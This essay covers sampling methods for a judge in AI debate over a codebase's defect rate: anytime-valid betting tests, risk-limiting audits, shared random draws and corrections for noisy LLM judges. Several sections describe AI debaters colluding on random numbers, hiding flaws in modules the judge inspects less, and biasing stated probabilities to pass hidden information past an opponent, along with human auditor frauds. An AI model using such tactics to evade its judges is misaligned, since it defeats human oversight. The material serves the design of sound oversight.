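Debaters have strong reasons to argue about when to stop examining items, so a judge would benefit from a test in which they cannot gain an advantage by choosing when to stop. Statisticians have developed a general theory of such tests, largely in the past decade. Its central idea is the e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent reforms in statistics, explains the e-value as the winnings of a bettor who wagers against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true.

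Suppose the challenger starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that at most 2% of functions are defective. His stake triples when the lottery draws a defective function and shrinks to about 0.96 of its value when it draws a sound one. If the rate is exactly 2%, he breaks even on average, because 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 1. If the rate is lower, he loses on average. His stake equals Wald's ratio.

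If the proponent's claim is true, the chance that the challenger's stake ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. If the chance were higher, a bettor who always quit on reaching $20 would end with more than the $1 he started with on average, which is impossible in a game that is fair or unfavorable to him. This holds regardless of how many draws there are or who decides to stop, so the challenger may stop whenever he likes, or ask for more functions whenever he is behind, without raising the risk of a false win above 5%.

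Wagers like these do not need a stopping rule fixed beforehand. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) presents this as an advantage over older sequential methods, which treat every decision to continue as part of a plan adopted in advance. People running a study often decide as they go, and parties to a debate would too. *Demonstration Experiments* (2026) also lets the experimenter choose which treatment to sample next, using an algorithm that tries to maximize the test statistic. In a dispute about a whole codebase, the functions must still be chosen by lottery, so only the freedom to decide when to stop applies.

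The proponent can place the opposite bet, against the claim that at least 6% of the functions are defective. Her $1 stake grows by about 4% with each sound function and falls to a third of its value with each defect, so she reaches $20 after 72 sound functions in a row. After the sample with three defects in 100, she has about $2.11 and the challenger has about 47 cents. Both are far from $20, so the judge should keep drawing functions or declare the question open.

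Keeping two separate bets also makes the verdict easier to interpret. If the true rate is about 3.7%, Wald's test is still likely to end with a winner, even though both parties are wrong. When the challenger's bet reaches $20, the judge can conclude only that the proponent's claim of at most 2% is probably false, not that the rate is 6%.

The theory also covers estimates, through what is called a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. A judge could publish the latest interval after examining each function. Some election audits use related rules to decide when to stop counting. However, the interval at any one sample size is wider than one designed for that size alone, so a judge who is certain to examine exactly 240 functions should use the ordinary test.

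Not every method of updating on evidence has this protection. Recent work found that Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions, though *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes a common belief that this holds generally. Comparing two exact rates, as in Wald's test, poses no problem, but a judge who spreads belief over many possible rates would need to check that the conditions hold.

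### The objection from Mood and Deming

All of these methods use the sampled functions to learn about the ones nobody examined. In 1943, the statistician Alexander Mood published a result that seems to show this can be impossible. If a factory process is stable, meaning that every item has the same fixed chance p of being defective regardless of the others, then the number of defects in a sample from a lot is uncorrelated with the number in the rest of the lot. If one lot's sample has many defects and another's has none, the unexamined items in the two lots are still, on average, equally good.

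Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, derives the result in two steps. The number of defects in a lot of N items follows the binomial distribution. Given that number, the count r in a sample of n follows the hypergeometric distribution. Combining the two shows that, whatever r turns out to be, the defects in the remainder follow a binomial distribution with N − n items and the same p. The expected number in the whole lot is therefore

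(N − n)p + r

Suppose an AI system writes functions by a stable process with a known defect rate of 4%, and the judge samples 100 of its 10,000 functions. If the sample has no defects, the expected total number of defects is 396. If it has ten, the expected total is 406. Ordinary projection, which applies the sample's defect rate to all 10,000 functions, would have given 0 and 1,000.

A sample is part of its lot, so the defect counts in the two are correlated, with a correlation of √(n/N). Barnett made this point in reply to Allison and Ude, who had concluded that an inspector learns nothing about a lot from a sample. The point is true but gives a debate judge little reassurance, because the correlation in the example is only 0.1 and exists only because the 100 sampled functions are among the 10,000.

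The formula treats the defect rate p as known, but p is what the parties in the codebase dispute disagree about. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the functions came from a process with a 2% defect rate or a 6% one. If a sample of 100 has no defects, the expected total is about 204 defects. If it has ten, the expected total is about 604. The sample helps predict defects in the remainder because it is evidence about the process that produced both. More generally, the number of defects in the sample is positively correlated with the number in the remainder whenever defect counts vary more between lots than a stable process with a single p would allow.

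That reply still relies on an assumption about how the defects arose, which random selection from a fixed codebase doesn't need. The codebase contains a fixed number of defective functions when the debate begins, and only the choice of sample is random. For any such number, the hypergeometric formula gives the probability of finding each possible number of defects in the sample. If an upper limit is too low at most 5% of the time for every possible number of defects in the codebase, it is too low at most 5% of the time overall, whether the defects came from a stable process, one careless programmer or someone who planted them before the draw.

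The statistician W. Edwards Deming shared Mood's doubts about inspecting factory output by sample, but he did not extend them to counting what a fixed collection contains. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, Deming (1975) separates enumerative studies, which lead to action on the material at hand, from analytic studies, which lead to action on the process behind it. One of his examples of an enumerative question is how many units in a lot are defective. Examining every unit would answer it, apart from errors in the examination, and a large enough random sample can reduce the sampling error to any level. For enumerative questions, he thought examples picked by judgement were worth no more than the reputation of the person who signs the report.

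Mood's result leaves a difficulty, because the 95% guarantee applies to the method and not to each result. In the earlier example of a system with a known defect rate of 4%, about 1.7% of codebases would yield a perfect sample of 100, and the judge would then declare that the rate is below 3%. That declaration would almost always be false, since the codebase would still have about 396 defects. The guarantee still holds because such samples are rare. But if a challenger could prove the 4% rate from a long record of similar work, they would be right to say that the perfect sample was luck, and the judge should consider that evidence.

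Such a record will rarely be available. Code from many programmers, or from an AI system working on tasks of varying difficulty, is unlikely to have one fixed defect rate, and the parties would probably contest any figure taken from earlier projects. If a reliable record existed, it could be more informative than a small sample, and the parties might reasonably debate whether the new codebase came from the same process.

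Mood's result also matters if, after the verdict, the proponent offers to repair the three defects found among the 100 sampled functions. Barnett considers the equivalent case in a factory, where an inspector replaces each defective item in the sample with a tested good one. The only defects left in the lot are then in the remainder, and if the process is stable, their number cannot be predicted from the sample count. In the codebase dispute, p is unknown, so the sample can still be used to estimate the defects in the other 9,900 functions. At a 3% defect rate, about 297 defects remain after the three repairs.

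A buyer may also want to know whether to commission the next codebase from the same AI system. In Deming's terms, this is an analytic question, and examining all 10,000 existing functions would not answer it. The next project may involve different tasks, a different version of the system or different instructions, and no formula for sampling the old code can measure the risk of those changes. Deming (1975) makes a related point in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*. He considers acceptance sampling an important method for deciding what to do with goods already on hand, but says it cannot add quality they lack.

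## Keeping the parties from steering the sample

The sample sizes above assume that the functions are drawn purely at random, and that nobody changes the codebase or the list in response to the draw. Both parties have reasons to break these assumptions, because the proponent wants sound functions in the sample and the challenger wants defective ones. Either can bias the sample without making a false statement about any function.

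| What a party does | Example from the codebase dispute | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibits favourable items | The challenger presents 30 defective functions as if they were typical | Estimate the rate only from functions that the lottery drew |
| Predicts the draw | The proponent learns which files the judge will open and cleans up those files | Fix the codebase first, then draw with a number nobody could have known earlier |
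| Alters items after the draw | The proponent repairs the drawn functions before the judge reads them | Examine a copy that both parties fixed before the draw |
| Leaves items out of the frame | The proponent lists 9,600 functions and omits 400 defective ones | Give the challenger time to look for missing functions before the draw |
| Resubmits until a lucky draw | The proponent edits a comment, calls the result a new version and asks for a new sample | Record every attempt and make all of them share one risk limit |

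If the challenger's 30 exhibits are confirmed defects, the judge can still count them by sampling only the other 9,970 functions and adding 30 to the projected total.

Leaving functions off the list can do more damage than biasing the draw. If the codebase has 600 defective functions and the proponent leaves out 400 of them, the defect rate on the list falls from 6% to 2.1%, and even a random sample will support her claim. But the challenger needs to name only one missing function, and the judge can quickly check that against the list.

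Resubmission can get a bad codebase accepted because every test has some chance of passing it. If that chance is 5%, a proponent who gets ten independent samples has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A judge can allow honest repairs and still control this risk by limiting the chance of a wrongful pass to 2.5% on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. This requires little extra sampling. To rule out a defect rate of 5%, the judge would need 72 sound functions on the first attempt and 86 on the second, compared with 59 for a single test.

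### Phar-Mor and the four stores

Two American retail chains steered audits of their stock. Phar-Mor, a discount drugstore chain, priced its goods so low that it lost money. *How to Steal $500 Million*, a PBS documentary (Gilmore, Judge and Solman, 1994), describes how Phar-Mor's accountants hid a $12 million loss. They divided it among 129 stores, about $93,000 each, and overstated the value of each store's stock by that amount.

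The auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had won the account with a very low bid and wanted to limit their costs. They checked the stock in only four stores, and Phar-Mor learned months in advance which stores those would be. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Ghost Goods* (2001), the company fully stocked those four and assigned the false inventory to the others. The article gives the total as 300 stores, not 129. The two accounts may describe different years, since the chain passed 300 stores before it collapsed. Both accounts include the four stores and the advance warning.

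The warning did more harm than the small sample of four stores. If 125 of the 129 stores had false stock and the auditors had drawn four by lottery on the morning of the count, the chance of drawing only the four stores without false stock would have been about 1 in 11 million. A larger sample would have helped if the company had concentrated the false stock in 30 stores, because four random visits would have missed all of them about a third of the time.

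A surprise visit would have exposed missing goods, but Phar-Mor also used methods that counting can't detect. Gilmore and colleagues give the example of a six-pack of Coke recorded at $2.30 when it might have sold for $1.98. An auditor who counted every six-pack would have found the right number. She could have caught the false value only by comparing the recorded price with what Phar-Mor paid its suppliers.

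### Crazy Eddie and the copied test counts

At Crazy Eddie, an electronics chain in the New York area, staff cheated after the auditors had chosen their sample. Sam E. Antar, the company's chief financial officer and a cousin of its founder, Eddie Antar, later testified for the government. In *The Crazy Eddie Fraud* (Antar, 2011), he says that the auditors watched the stock counts in only about half the stores, which left the company nearly free to invent figures in the rest.

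In the stores they did visit, the auditors counted a random sample of items themselves. Crazy Eddie's employees brought them coffee and offered to photocopy their test counts. The auditors left with copies of their test counts but not of the store's full count. The company knew which figures the auditors could check, and it inflated the others. Antar estimates that lax procedures at the counts let the company overstate its stock by $10 million to $12 million in the 1986 financial year.

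The SEC (1997), the US securities regulator, gives some independent support. When Eddie Antar pleaded guilty, he admitted under oath that he had caused count sheets or inventory tickets to be falsified at the count of 2 March 1986, which overstated the stock by about $10 million. The SEC's summary doesn't mention the copied test counts, so we have only his cousin's word for that detail. It is plausible, though, since the Journal of Accountancy lists the same trick among the common ways companies deceive auditors.

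The auditors could have prevented this by taking a copy of every count sheet with them. The company could then not have changed the untested counts unnoticed, so knowing which items had been tested would have been useless to it. By 1987 the company could learn even more about the audit, because the auditors kept their working papers in locked boxes on the premises and the audit manager hid the keys in a paper clip box in an unsecured desk. Antar (2006) told the SEC a similar story in a letter.

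Crazy Eddie also exploited an incomplete frame. Antar asked a friendly supplier to deliver $3 million to $4 million of goods before the end of the 1986 financial year and to delay its bills until after the audit. The stock count included the goods, but the accounts omitted the debt, so an auditor who sampled the recorded debts could not have found it.

A sample is also useless if nobody acts on the result. In 1987 the auditors checked what Crazy Eddie owed to three of its thousands of suppliers. All three reported large discrepancies, and Sony alone claimed about $5 million more than the company had recorded. Antar says the auditors contacted none of the three about the discrepancies. They had already signed off on the accounts, which in his view left them with no incentive to continue.

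### Fixing a codebase before the draw

A codebase is easier to secure than a warehouse. Before the draw, the proponent can publish a cryptographic hash of the files, which is a short string computed from their contents. Changing a single character in any file would almost certainly change the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different set of files with the same hash. The parties can also publish hashes of the ordered list of functions and of their marks, which record whether they say each function is sound or defective. The judge later recomputes the hashes and rejects any file or list that doesn't match.

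With this commitment in place, the judge can announce the sample publicly. Phar-Mor's auditors needed surprise because a company can move goods between stores, but a proponent who learns that function 3,121 is in the sample cannot change the committed copy. The same method works for the text of a novel or a plan. A hash only proves that the text has not changed, so the parties still have to argue about whether the list was complete.

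### How election officials audit a count

Election officials have to convince losing candidates and their supporters, who may suspect the officials themselves. In the late 2000s the statistician Philip Stark developed the risk-limiting audit, which checks a reported election result against a random sample of paper ballots. Colorado ran the first regular statewide audits of this kind in 2017. The steps are as follows:

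1. Officials prepare a ballot manifest, which lists every container of ballots and how many it holds. They should build it without relying on the voting machines, because the audit is a check on those machines.
2. They publish the reported result. If the machines recorded how they read each ballot, officials fix those records too.
3. At a public meeting, people roll ten-sided dice to produce a long number called the seed. Colorado uses 20 digits.
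4. A published program turns the seed into a list of ballots, such as the 212th ballot in box 34. Anyone can run the program and get the same list.
5. Officials retrieve those ballots and people read them by eye.
6. A stopping rule fixed in advance determines whether the sample supports the reported winner strongly enough to end the audit.
7. If it doesn't, officials draw more ballots. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result.

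The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will end without a full count when the reported winner actually lost. Officials should publish the manifest before rolling the dice. Otherwise, someone could use the roll to arrange the boxes so that the program picked the ballots they wanted.

Suppose a machine count of 100,000 ballots gives one candidate 55% and the other 45%. In a ballot-polling audit, auditors look only at the votes on the sampled ballots. The audit starts with a score of 1. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. For a risk limit of 5%, the audit ends when the score reaches 20, by the same reasoning as for the challenger's bet in the codebase dispute.

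If the reported shares are right, this takes about 600 ballots on average. A sample of 600 that splits 330 to 270 gives a score of 20.2, which is enough. If the split is 315 to 285, the reported winner is still ahead in the sample, but the score is about 1 and officials have to keep drawing.

A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots because people check each sampled ballot against the machine's record of it. Giving one of the loser's votes to the winner changes the margin by two votes, so a 10-point margin could be wrong enough to change the winner only if the machine misread at least 5% of the ballots. Ruling out an error rate of 5% takes 59 ballots with no discrepancies, the same number as for functions. In practice, officials use rules that tolerate a few discrepancies and need slightly more ballots. With a 2-point margin, ballot polling would take about 15,000 ballots on average, and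 a comparison audit with no discrepancies would take 299.

Georgia audited its 2020 presidential election with a full hand count because the margin was so small. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about a quarter of a percentage point, so a ballot-polling audit with a risk limit of 10% would have needed well over half a million ballots on average. The state instead had its 159 counties count all of the roughly five million ballots. Biden won the hand count by 12,284 votes, compared with 12,670 in the certified result. The counties also found votes missing from the original count, including about 2,600 ballots that Floyd County had never scanned and 2,755 votes on a memory card that Fayette County had not uploaded.

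Stark has objected to treating such counts as proof that the right candidate won. Most of Georgia's voters used touchscreens that printed their ballots, and if voters don't check the printout, a hand count can confirm only what the machines printed. Debate has a similar weakness, because a judge may misread a sampled function even when the sample was drawn perfectly.

The comparison method could save a debate judge a lot of work. Suppose the proponent marks 200 functions as defective and the other 9,800 as sound, and commits to these marks before the draw. If the true rate were 5% or more, at least 300 of the functions she marked as sound would be defective. A random sample of 99 functions that included none of these would rule out a rate that high at 95% confidence. Without marks, the judge needed about 370 functions to separate a 2% rate from a 5% one, though that design also protected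 an honest proponent from an unlucky sample. In this simple version, a single defective function that she had marked as sound would defeat her case, so she needs to know fairly well where her defects are.

### A random number from two parties who distrust each other

Two AI debaters can't roll dice together, and each may distrust any number the other proposes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) includes a simple solution as one step of a longer debate protocol. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They then add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point (the sum modulo 1).

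In the codebase dispute, the parties could number the functions from 0 to 9,999 and use four decimal places. If the proponent supplies 0.7304 and the challenger 0.5817, the sum is 1.3121. Dropping the 1 leaves 0.3121, so the judge examines function 3,121.

If the numbers from 0 to 1 are arranged around a circle, adding the proponent's number rotates the challenger's number by a fixed amount. If the challenger picked his number uniformly at random, every point on the circle was equally likely before the rotation and remains so after it. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the result is uniform as long as at least one party's number is uniformly random and neither number depends on the other.

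If the challenger sees 0.7304 before answering, he controls the result. To get function 42 he supplies 0.2738, because the sum is 1.0042. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having each debater ask a separate copy of the other for a number, and the copies can't communicate. Alternatively, each party can publish a hash of its number before either reveals its number. With only 10,000 possible numbers, an opponent could hash them all and look for a match, so each party should attach a long random string to its number before hashing it.

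The party that reveals last can still cheat by refusing to reveal. Suppose 6% of functions are defective and the proponent knows which ones. If she can refuse once per draw and get a new draw, she will refuse whenever a defective function comes up. Only 0.36% of the functions the judge examines will then be defective. The judge can remove this incentive by counting a refusal by the proponent as a defect, and a refusal by the challenger as a sound function.

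The method gives no protection if the parties collude. They can agree on 0.7304 and 0.2738 beforehand, and the judge will see two ordinary numbers that select function 42. Even as opponents, two debaters built from the same model might coordinate without exchanging a message, or produce similar numbers because they work the same way. Language models asked for a random number also tend to produce some values more often than others.

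The judge can guard against both problems by contributing a third number, from dice or a public source that nobody controls. A formal computer-checked version of the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses outside randomness instead of the two debaters' numbers. If the parties generate one seed for the whole sample, it should be much longer than four digits, because four digits allow only 10,000 possible samples and a party could examine them all before committing to a list.

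### When to look harder at risky code

Uniform random sampling is as likely to select a function that rounds a figure for display as one that transfers money. Auditors often prefer to concentrate on risky items, but an opponent who knows this can move the problems elsewhere. Arms control researchers began studying this conflict in the 1960s using inspection games, in which an inspector with limited time faces someone who chooses where to break the rules.

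Suppose the proponent can hide one flaw in either a payments module or a display module, and the judge has time to search only one. A hidden flaw is worth 3 to the proponent in payments and 1 in display, and a flaw the judge finds is worth nothing. She knows the judge's rule for choosing which module to search, but not the outcome of any random choice it involves.

| Judge's rule | Her average gain in payments | Her average gain in display | Best she can do |
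|---|---|---|---|
| Always search payments | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Search either with equal chance | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Search payments 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The judge does best by searching payments 75% of the time, which makes both hiding places equally attractive. In this example, risk-based selection beats uniform selection and works best when it stays random. Even always searching payments, though predictable, beats an even split because it lets less harm through.

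If a flaw in either module is worth the same to the proponent, the judge should search each module half the time, even if past defects mostly turned up in payments. A proponent who can put a flaw anywhere with equal ease will avoid the module with the bad record. The record becomes useful again if moving the flaw takes extra effort. Suppose each hidden flaw is worth 1 to her, but getting one past the automatic tests in the display module takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.4. The judge should then search payments 70% of the time, which limits her expected gain to 0.3, compared with 0.5 under an even split.

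So the judge should give more attention to places where an opponent has more to gain, and rely on past defect rates only to the extent that the opponent can't adapt to them. In many disputes the opponent can't adapt much, because the code existed before anyone planned a debate and the proponent has committed to it. These limits are weaker when an AI system writes the code knowing that a debate will follow and knowing which parts the judge tends to examine.

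These games are about catching a flaw, but the codebase dispute is about a rate. If the judge draws payment functions more often than others, the raw share of defective functions in the sample no longer estimates the rate for the whole codebase. The judge has to correct for each function's chance of being drawn, and that chance must be above zero for every function.

### Steering with true claims

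Even with a fair lottery, debaters can choose what to tell the judge about each drawn function. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies debaters who lead the judge to the correct verdict but choose their arguments to influence what else the judge learns. In its example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence hinting that neglected maintenance is the cause. In the codebase dispute, a challenger could win honestly while always choosing the explanation that casts the most blame on one contractor.

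Holland and colleagues analyse this mathematically in the protocol with the joint random number. At each step of a long computation, one debater states the probability that the next bit is 1, and the random number determines the bit. A debater who wants to convey a hidden yes-or-no fact can raise each stated probability by a small amount Δ for yes, or lower it by Δ for no. Each change is too small for the opponent to challenge successfully, but together the changes shift the pattern of bits.

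They prove that for small enough Δ, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself outputs 1. Meanwhile, the information conveyed over T steps grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed share of the uncertainty about the hidden fact. (Their discussion gives the rate as ΔT, but the theorem has the square.)

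The guarantee covers only very small changes. When the final answer is about as sensitive as the individual judgements behind it, Δ must be below 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps, far more than a debate over a few hundred functions would take. But people's choices of evidence and emphasis can be much less subtle than a shift of 1/2,400 in a probability. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't measure how strongly such choices would influence a real judge.

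The random number in this protocol is fair, but the debater can still steer the sample because she states the probability that the number is compared with. A uniform lottery over functions prevents this, because every function has the same chance of being drawn and neither party sets that chance. In another example from Holland and colleagues, a program searches a list for any marked entry, and three quarters of the marked entries are in one half. If it searches uniformly at random, its answer comes from that half 75% of the time, which matches the list. If it favours one half according to a secret, its answers are all still correct, but they also convey information about the secret.

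Random selection stops the debaters from choosing which functions the judge sees, but they still choose which true things to say about them, in what order, and with what emphasis. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a bias that persists across many steps, even if no single step is far enough off to challenge. Over a window of W steps, this check can catch a constant bias roughly √W times smaller than a check of one step could. In their model, a debater with a bias above that level wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater with a correct claim wins at least 60% of the time. However, the judge has to check a whole window of statements instead of one.

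For sampled functions, a judge could also limit what the debaters submit. The challenger might be allowed to submit only an input, the output the specification requires and the output the function gives. This would leave little room for hints about a contractor, but it would be too restrictive for a scene in a novel, where most of the case for a defect is interpretation.

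## When the judge misjudges a sampled item

Drawing functions at random from a committed list gives the judge a fair sample, but the judge may still misread them. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, which covers every part of audit risk that doesn't come from examining only a sample, so it would remain even if the judge examined every function.

The PCAOB holds that an audit firm can make this risk negligible through planning, supervision and sound management. A debate judge, who is weaker than both debaters, can't count on that.

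Suppose the proponent is right and 200 of the 10,000 functions are defective. The judge misses 20% of the defective functions and raises a false alarm on 3% of the sound ones. If the judge examined the whole codebase, the verdicts would be:

| | Judge says defective | Judge says sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective functions | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound functions | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| All functions | 454 | 9,546 | 10,000 |

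The judge would report a defect rate of about 4.5%, more than twice the true rate, and nearly two thirds of the functions it marked defective would be sound. The 3% false alarm rate causes more errors here than the 20% miss rate because there are 49 times as many sound functions as defective ones.

A larger sample makes an honest proponent more likely to lose. The earlier test for telling 2% from 6% used 259 draws and allowed nine defects, so that a codebase with a 2% defect rate would fail less than 5% of the time. With this judge, it fails about 74% of the time. If the judge examines ten times as many functions and allows 90 defects, it fails more than 99% of the time. The parties disagree about the true defect rate, but the extra draws only give a more precise estimate of how often this judge calls a function defective.

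The direction of the error depends on the true defect rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true rate at which false alarms and misses cancel out. For this judge it is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.20), or about 13%. Below that rate the judge reports too many defects, and above it too few. Both parties' figures are well below 13%, so this judge's mistakes favour the challenger.

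### Correcting for known error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Let θ be the true defect rate, f the false alarm rate and m the miss rate. The judge correctly flags a share 1 − m of the defective functions and wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones, so the observed rate is

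p = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the example, this is (0.0454 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.03), or 0.0154 / 0.77, which recovers the true 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI judges. The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates defective functions from sound ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

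Correcting for the judge's errors requires more draws, even when the judge knows both error rates exactly. True defect rates of 2% and 6% would produce observed rates of 4.5% and 7.6%, so the gap shrinks from four points to about three. Telling the two rates apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 640 draws, compared with 240 for a perfect judge.

Normally nobody knows the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set, a separate group of items with true answers from people and verdicts from the AI judge. Their variance formula adds the uncertainty in those estimates to the sampling uncertainty, then divides the sum by J². The table applies the formula to a codebase with a true defect rate of 2%.

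| What the judge has | 95% margin around the estimate |
|---|---|
| Perfect verdicts on 240 functions | ±1.8 points |
| Imperfect verdicts on 240 functions, with error rates known exactly | ±3.4 points |
| Imperfect verdicts on 240 functions, with error rates estimated from 100 sound and 100 defective functions | ±5.5 points |
| The same calibration set, with verdicts on all 10,000 functions | ±4.3 points |

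These margins are approximate, and the lower end of the interval stops at zero. In the last two rows, the interval around 2% includes the challenger's 6%. Examining the entire codebase barely narrows the interval, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the false alarm rate. With 100 sound functions for calibration, the judge would expect about three false alarms, but could easily see one or six.

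Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot, perhaps ten calibration items of each kind, and then choosing the rest to narrow the interval as much as possible. At a low defect rate, this means labelling mostly sound functions. With 190 sound and ten defective functions, the margin in the third row would fall from 5.5 to 4.7 points. But sound functions are harder to label. A programmer can make a known defective function by inserting a bug, but she has to rule out every bug to certify a function as sound.

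The correction can also return impossible values. If the judge flags five functions in 240, the observed rate of 2.1% is below the 3% false alarm rate, and the formula gives a defect rate of about −1.2%. This happened with real data in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used an AI judge to check whether AI recommenders had suggested items missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the judge's specificity (the equivalent of 1 − f) was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper reports the raw rates as its main result.

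At the other extreme, a judge may report no defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that checks conversations in which AI agents carry out transactions. The judge caught about a fifth of the known patterns of failure and reported a defect rate of zero in the study's main batch. No correction can recover the true rate from a reported rate of zero. If the judge had reported a rate of 10%, the true rate might have been anywhere from 29% to 56%. The study presents even this range as a rough illustration, because it measured the judge's catch rate on patterns of failure, not on single turns of conversation.

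In the simplest audit test, 59 sound functions rule out a defect rate of 5% or higher. If the judge catches only a fifth of defects and never raises a false alarm, 59 verdicts of "sound" rule out only a true rate of 25% or higher.

### Error rates measured somewhere else

A judge's error rates from one calibration set apply to a later dispute only if the judge misses the same share of defective functions, and raises false alarms on the same share of sound ones, in both the calibration set and the disputed codebase. The two need not contain the same share of defects, which Lee and colleagues present as an advantage of the Rogan-Gladen method over its rivals.

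That assumption can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade two small models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's J was 0.38 on the first model's answers but only 0.09 on the second's, so it could hardly tell the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, one comparison ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge, correcting the verdicts with badly mismatched error rates gave a worse comparison than using the raw verdicts.

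The codebase dispute is just as sensitive. Suppose the judge's false alarm rate was 3% on earlier projects but is 6% on this one, perhaps because the code is written in an unfamiliar style. A true defect rate of 2% would produce an observed rate of 7.5%. Correcting with the old 3% rate would give 5.8%, almost exactly the rate the challenger claimed.

Calibrating on the sample itself is safer. Fiedler also tested PPI++, which starts from the true labels in a calibration set and uses the judge's other verdicts to refine the estimate. Suppose the judge examines 1,000 functions and flags 45 (4.5%). A panel of experts then re-examines 200 of them, drawn at random, as the calibration set. The panel finds four defects (2%) among these 200, and the judge had flagged ten (5%). The judge's rate is half a percentage point lower for the full sample than for the calibration set, so the simplest version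 of the method lowers the panel's 2% by the same amount, to 1.5%. PPI++ gives this adjustment less weight when the judge's verdicts are less informative. In Fiedler's simulations, its confidence intervals contained the true rate about as often as intended, even when the judge was poor.

The panel should not see the judge's verdicts before giving its own. In the study of recommenders, the labelling form showed people the AI judge's answer, which probably pulled their labels towards it, according to the paper.

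All of these methods assume that somebody can find out whether some of the functions are defective. For code, experts with more time or a complete set of tests could often do this. But the experts may also misjudge the functions that the judge gets wrong. If the parties calibrate only on functions that experts can easily settle, they will probably underestimate the judge's error rates on the others.

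### Errors that everyone shares

Some errors are random, meaning that the same judge, or another equally good one, might get the function right on a second look. Repeating the judgment removes most of these. If three judges each have the error rates above, make their mistakes independently and decide by majority, the false alarm rate falls from 3% to about 0.3% and the miss rate from 20% to about 10%. The observed rate for a codebase with a 2% defect rate would then be about 2.05%.

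If all three judges misread the same functions, the vote won't correct their errors. AI judges built from the same model could easily share blind spots, as could human judges who learned to program from the same textbooks, and their agreement would make them look reliable.

A judge who knows roughly how many such errors to expect, but not where they are, can still reason about the worst case. The judge in the table makes 334 mistakes in 10,000 verdicts. If the parties knew only that total, an observed defect rate of 4.5% would be consistent with any true rate from 1.2% to 7.9%. To distinguish a 2% rate from a 6% rate using only the total number of mistakes, the judge would have to be wrong on fewer than 2% of functions, even after examining the whole codebase.

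The rules can allow for these errors. For example, the challenger could overturn up to 1% of the judge's verdicts without giving reasons, and the proponent would win only if her claim still held afterwards. For a defect rate, this is the same as lowering the buyer's limit from 5% to 4%. An honest proponent with a true rate of 2% could still win with a good judge. But an allowance large enough to cover all the mistakes of the judge in the table would make the honest proponent lose every time.

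Nobody can measure the right allowance directly without an independent source of truth. The parties could commission a slower, more expert review of some functions and see how often it reverses the judge. They could also raise the allowance until honest proponents start to lose, then lower it a little, but that would show only how large an allowance honest proponents can withstand.

Random selection gives some protection when nobody knows which functions the judge will misread. One misread function can decide the dispute in the halving game, but in a sample it changes the count by one, and neither party can fill the sample with functions that the judge tends to misread. The parties can still choose which questions to ask about the functions drawn. A judge who reads ordinary code well may do much worse when a skilled debater asks whether some bizarre input counts as permitted, and a calibration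 set of ordinary questions would not reveal that weakness.

### Arguing about each item

Debate could reduce these errors if the parties argued about each sampled function before the judge ruled on it. Elasky and colleagues ran a fairly close test on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In their experiment, a critic responds to a stronger model's solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with hearing only the model that wrote the solution. The score, macro-F1, weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally. The last two columns show how often, in the transcripts the researchers reviewed, judges that reached the correct verdict had done their own checking.

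| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score | Checked, without a critic | Checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

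The last two changes, which are too small to distinguish from zero, came from the two judges that checked less with a critic present. The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. It fell to 7.3 points in the first pairing when the judge had a simpler prompt. With the original prompt and a stronger judge, it fell to 3.3 points, because that judge already did well without the critic.

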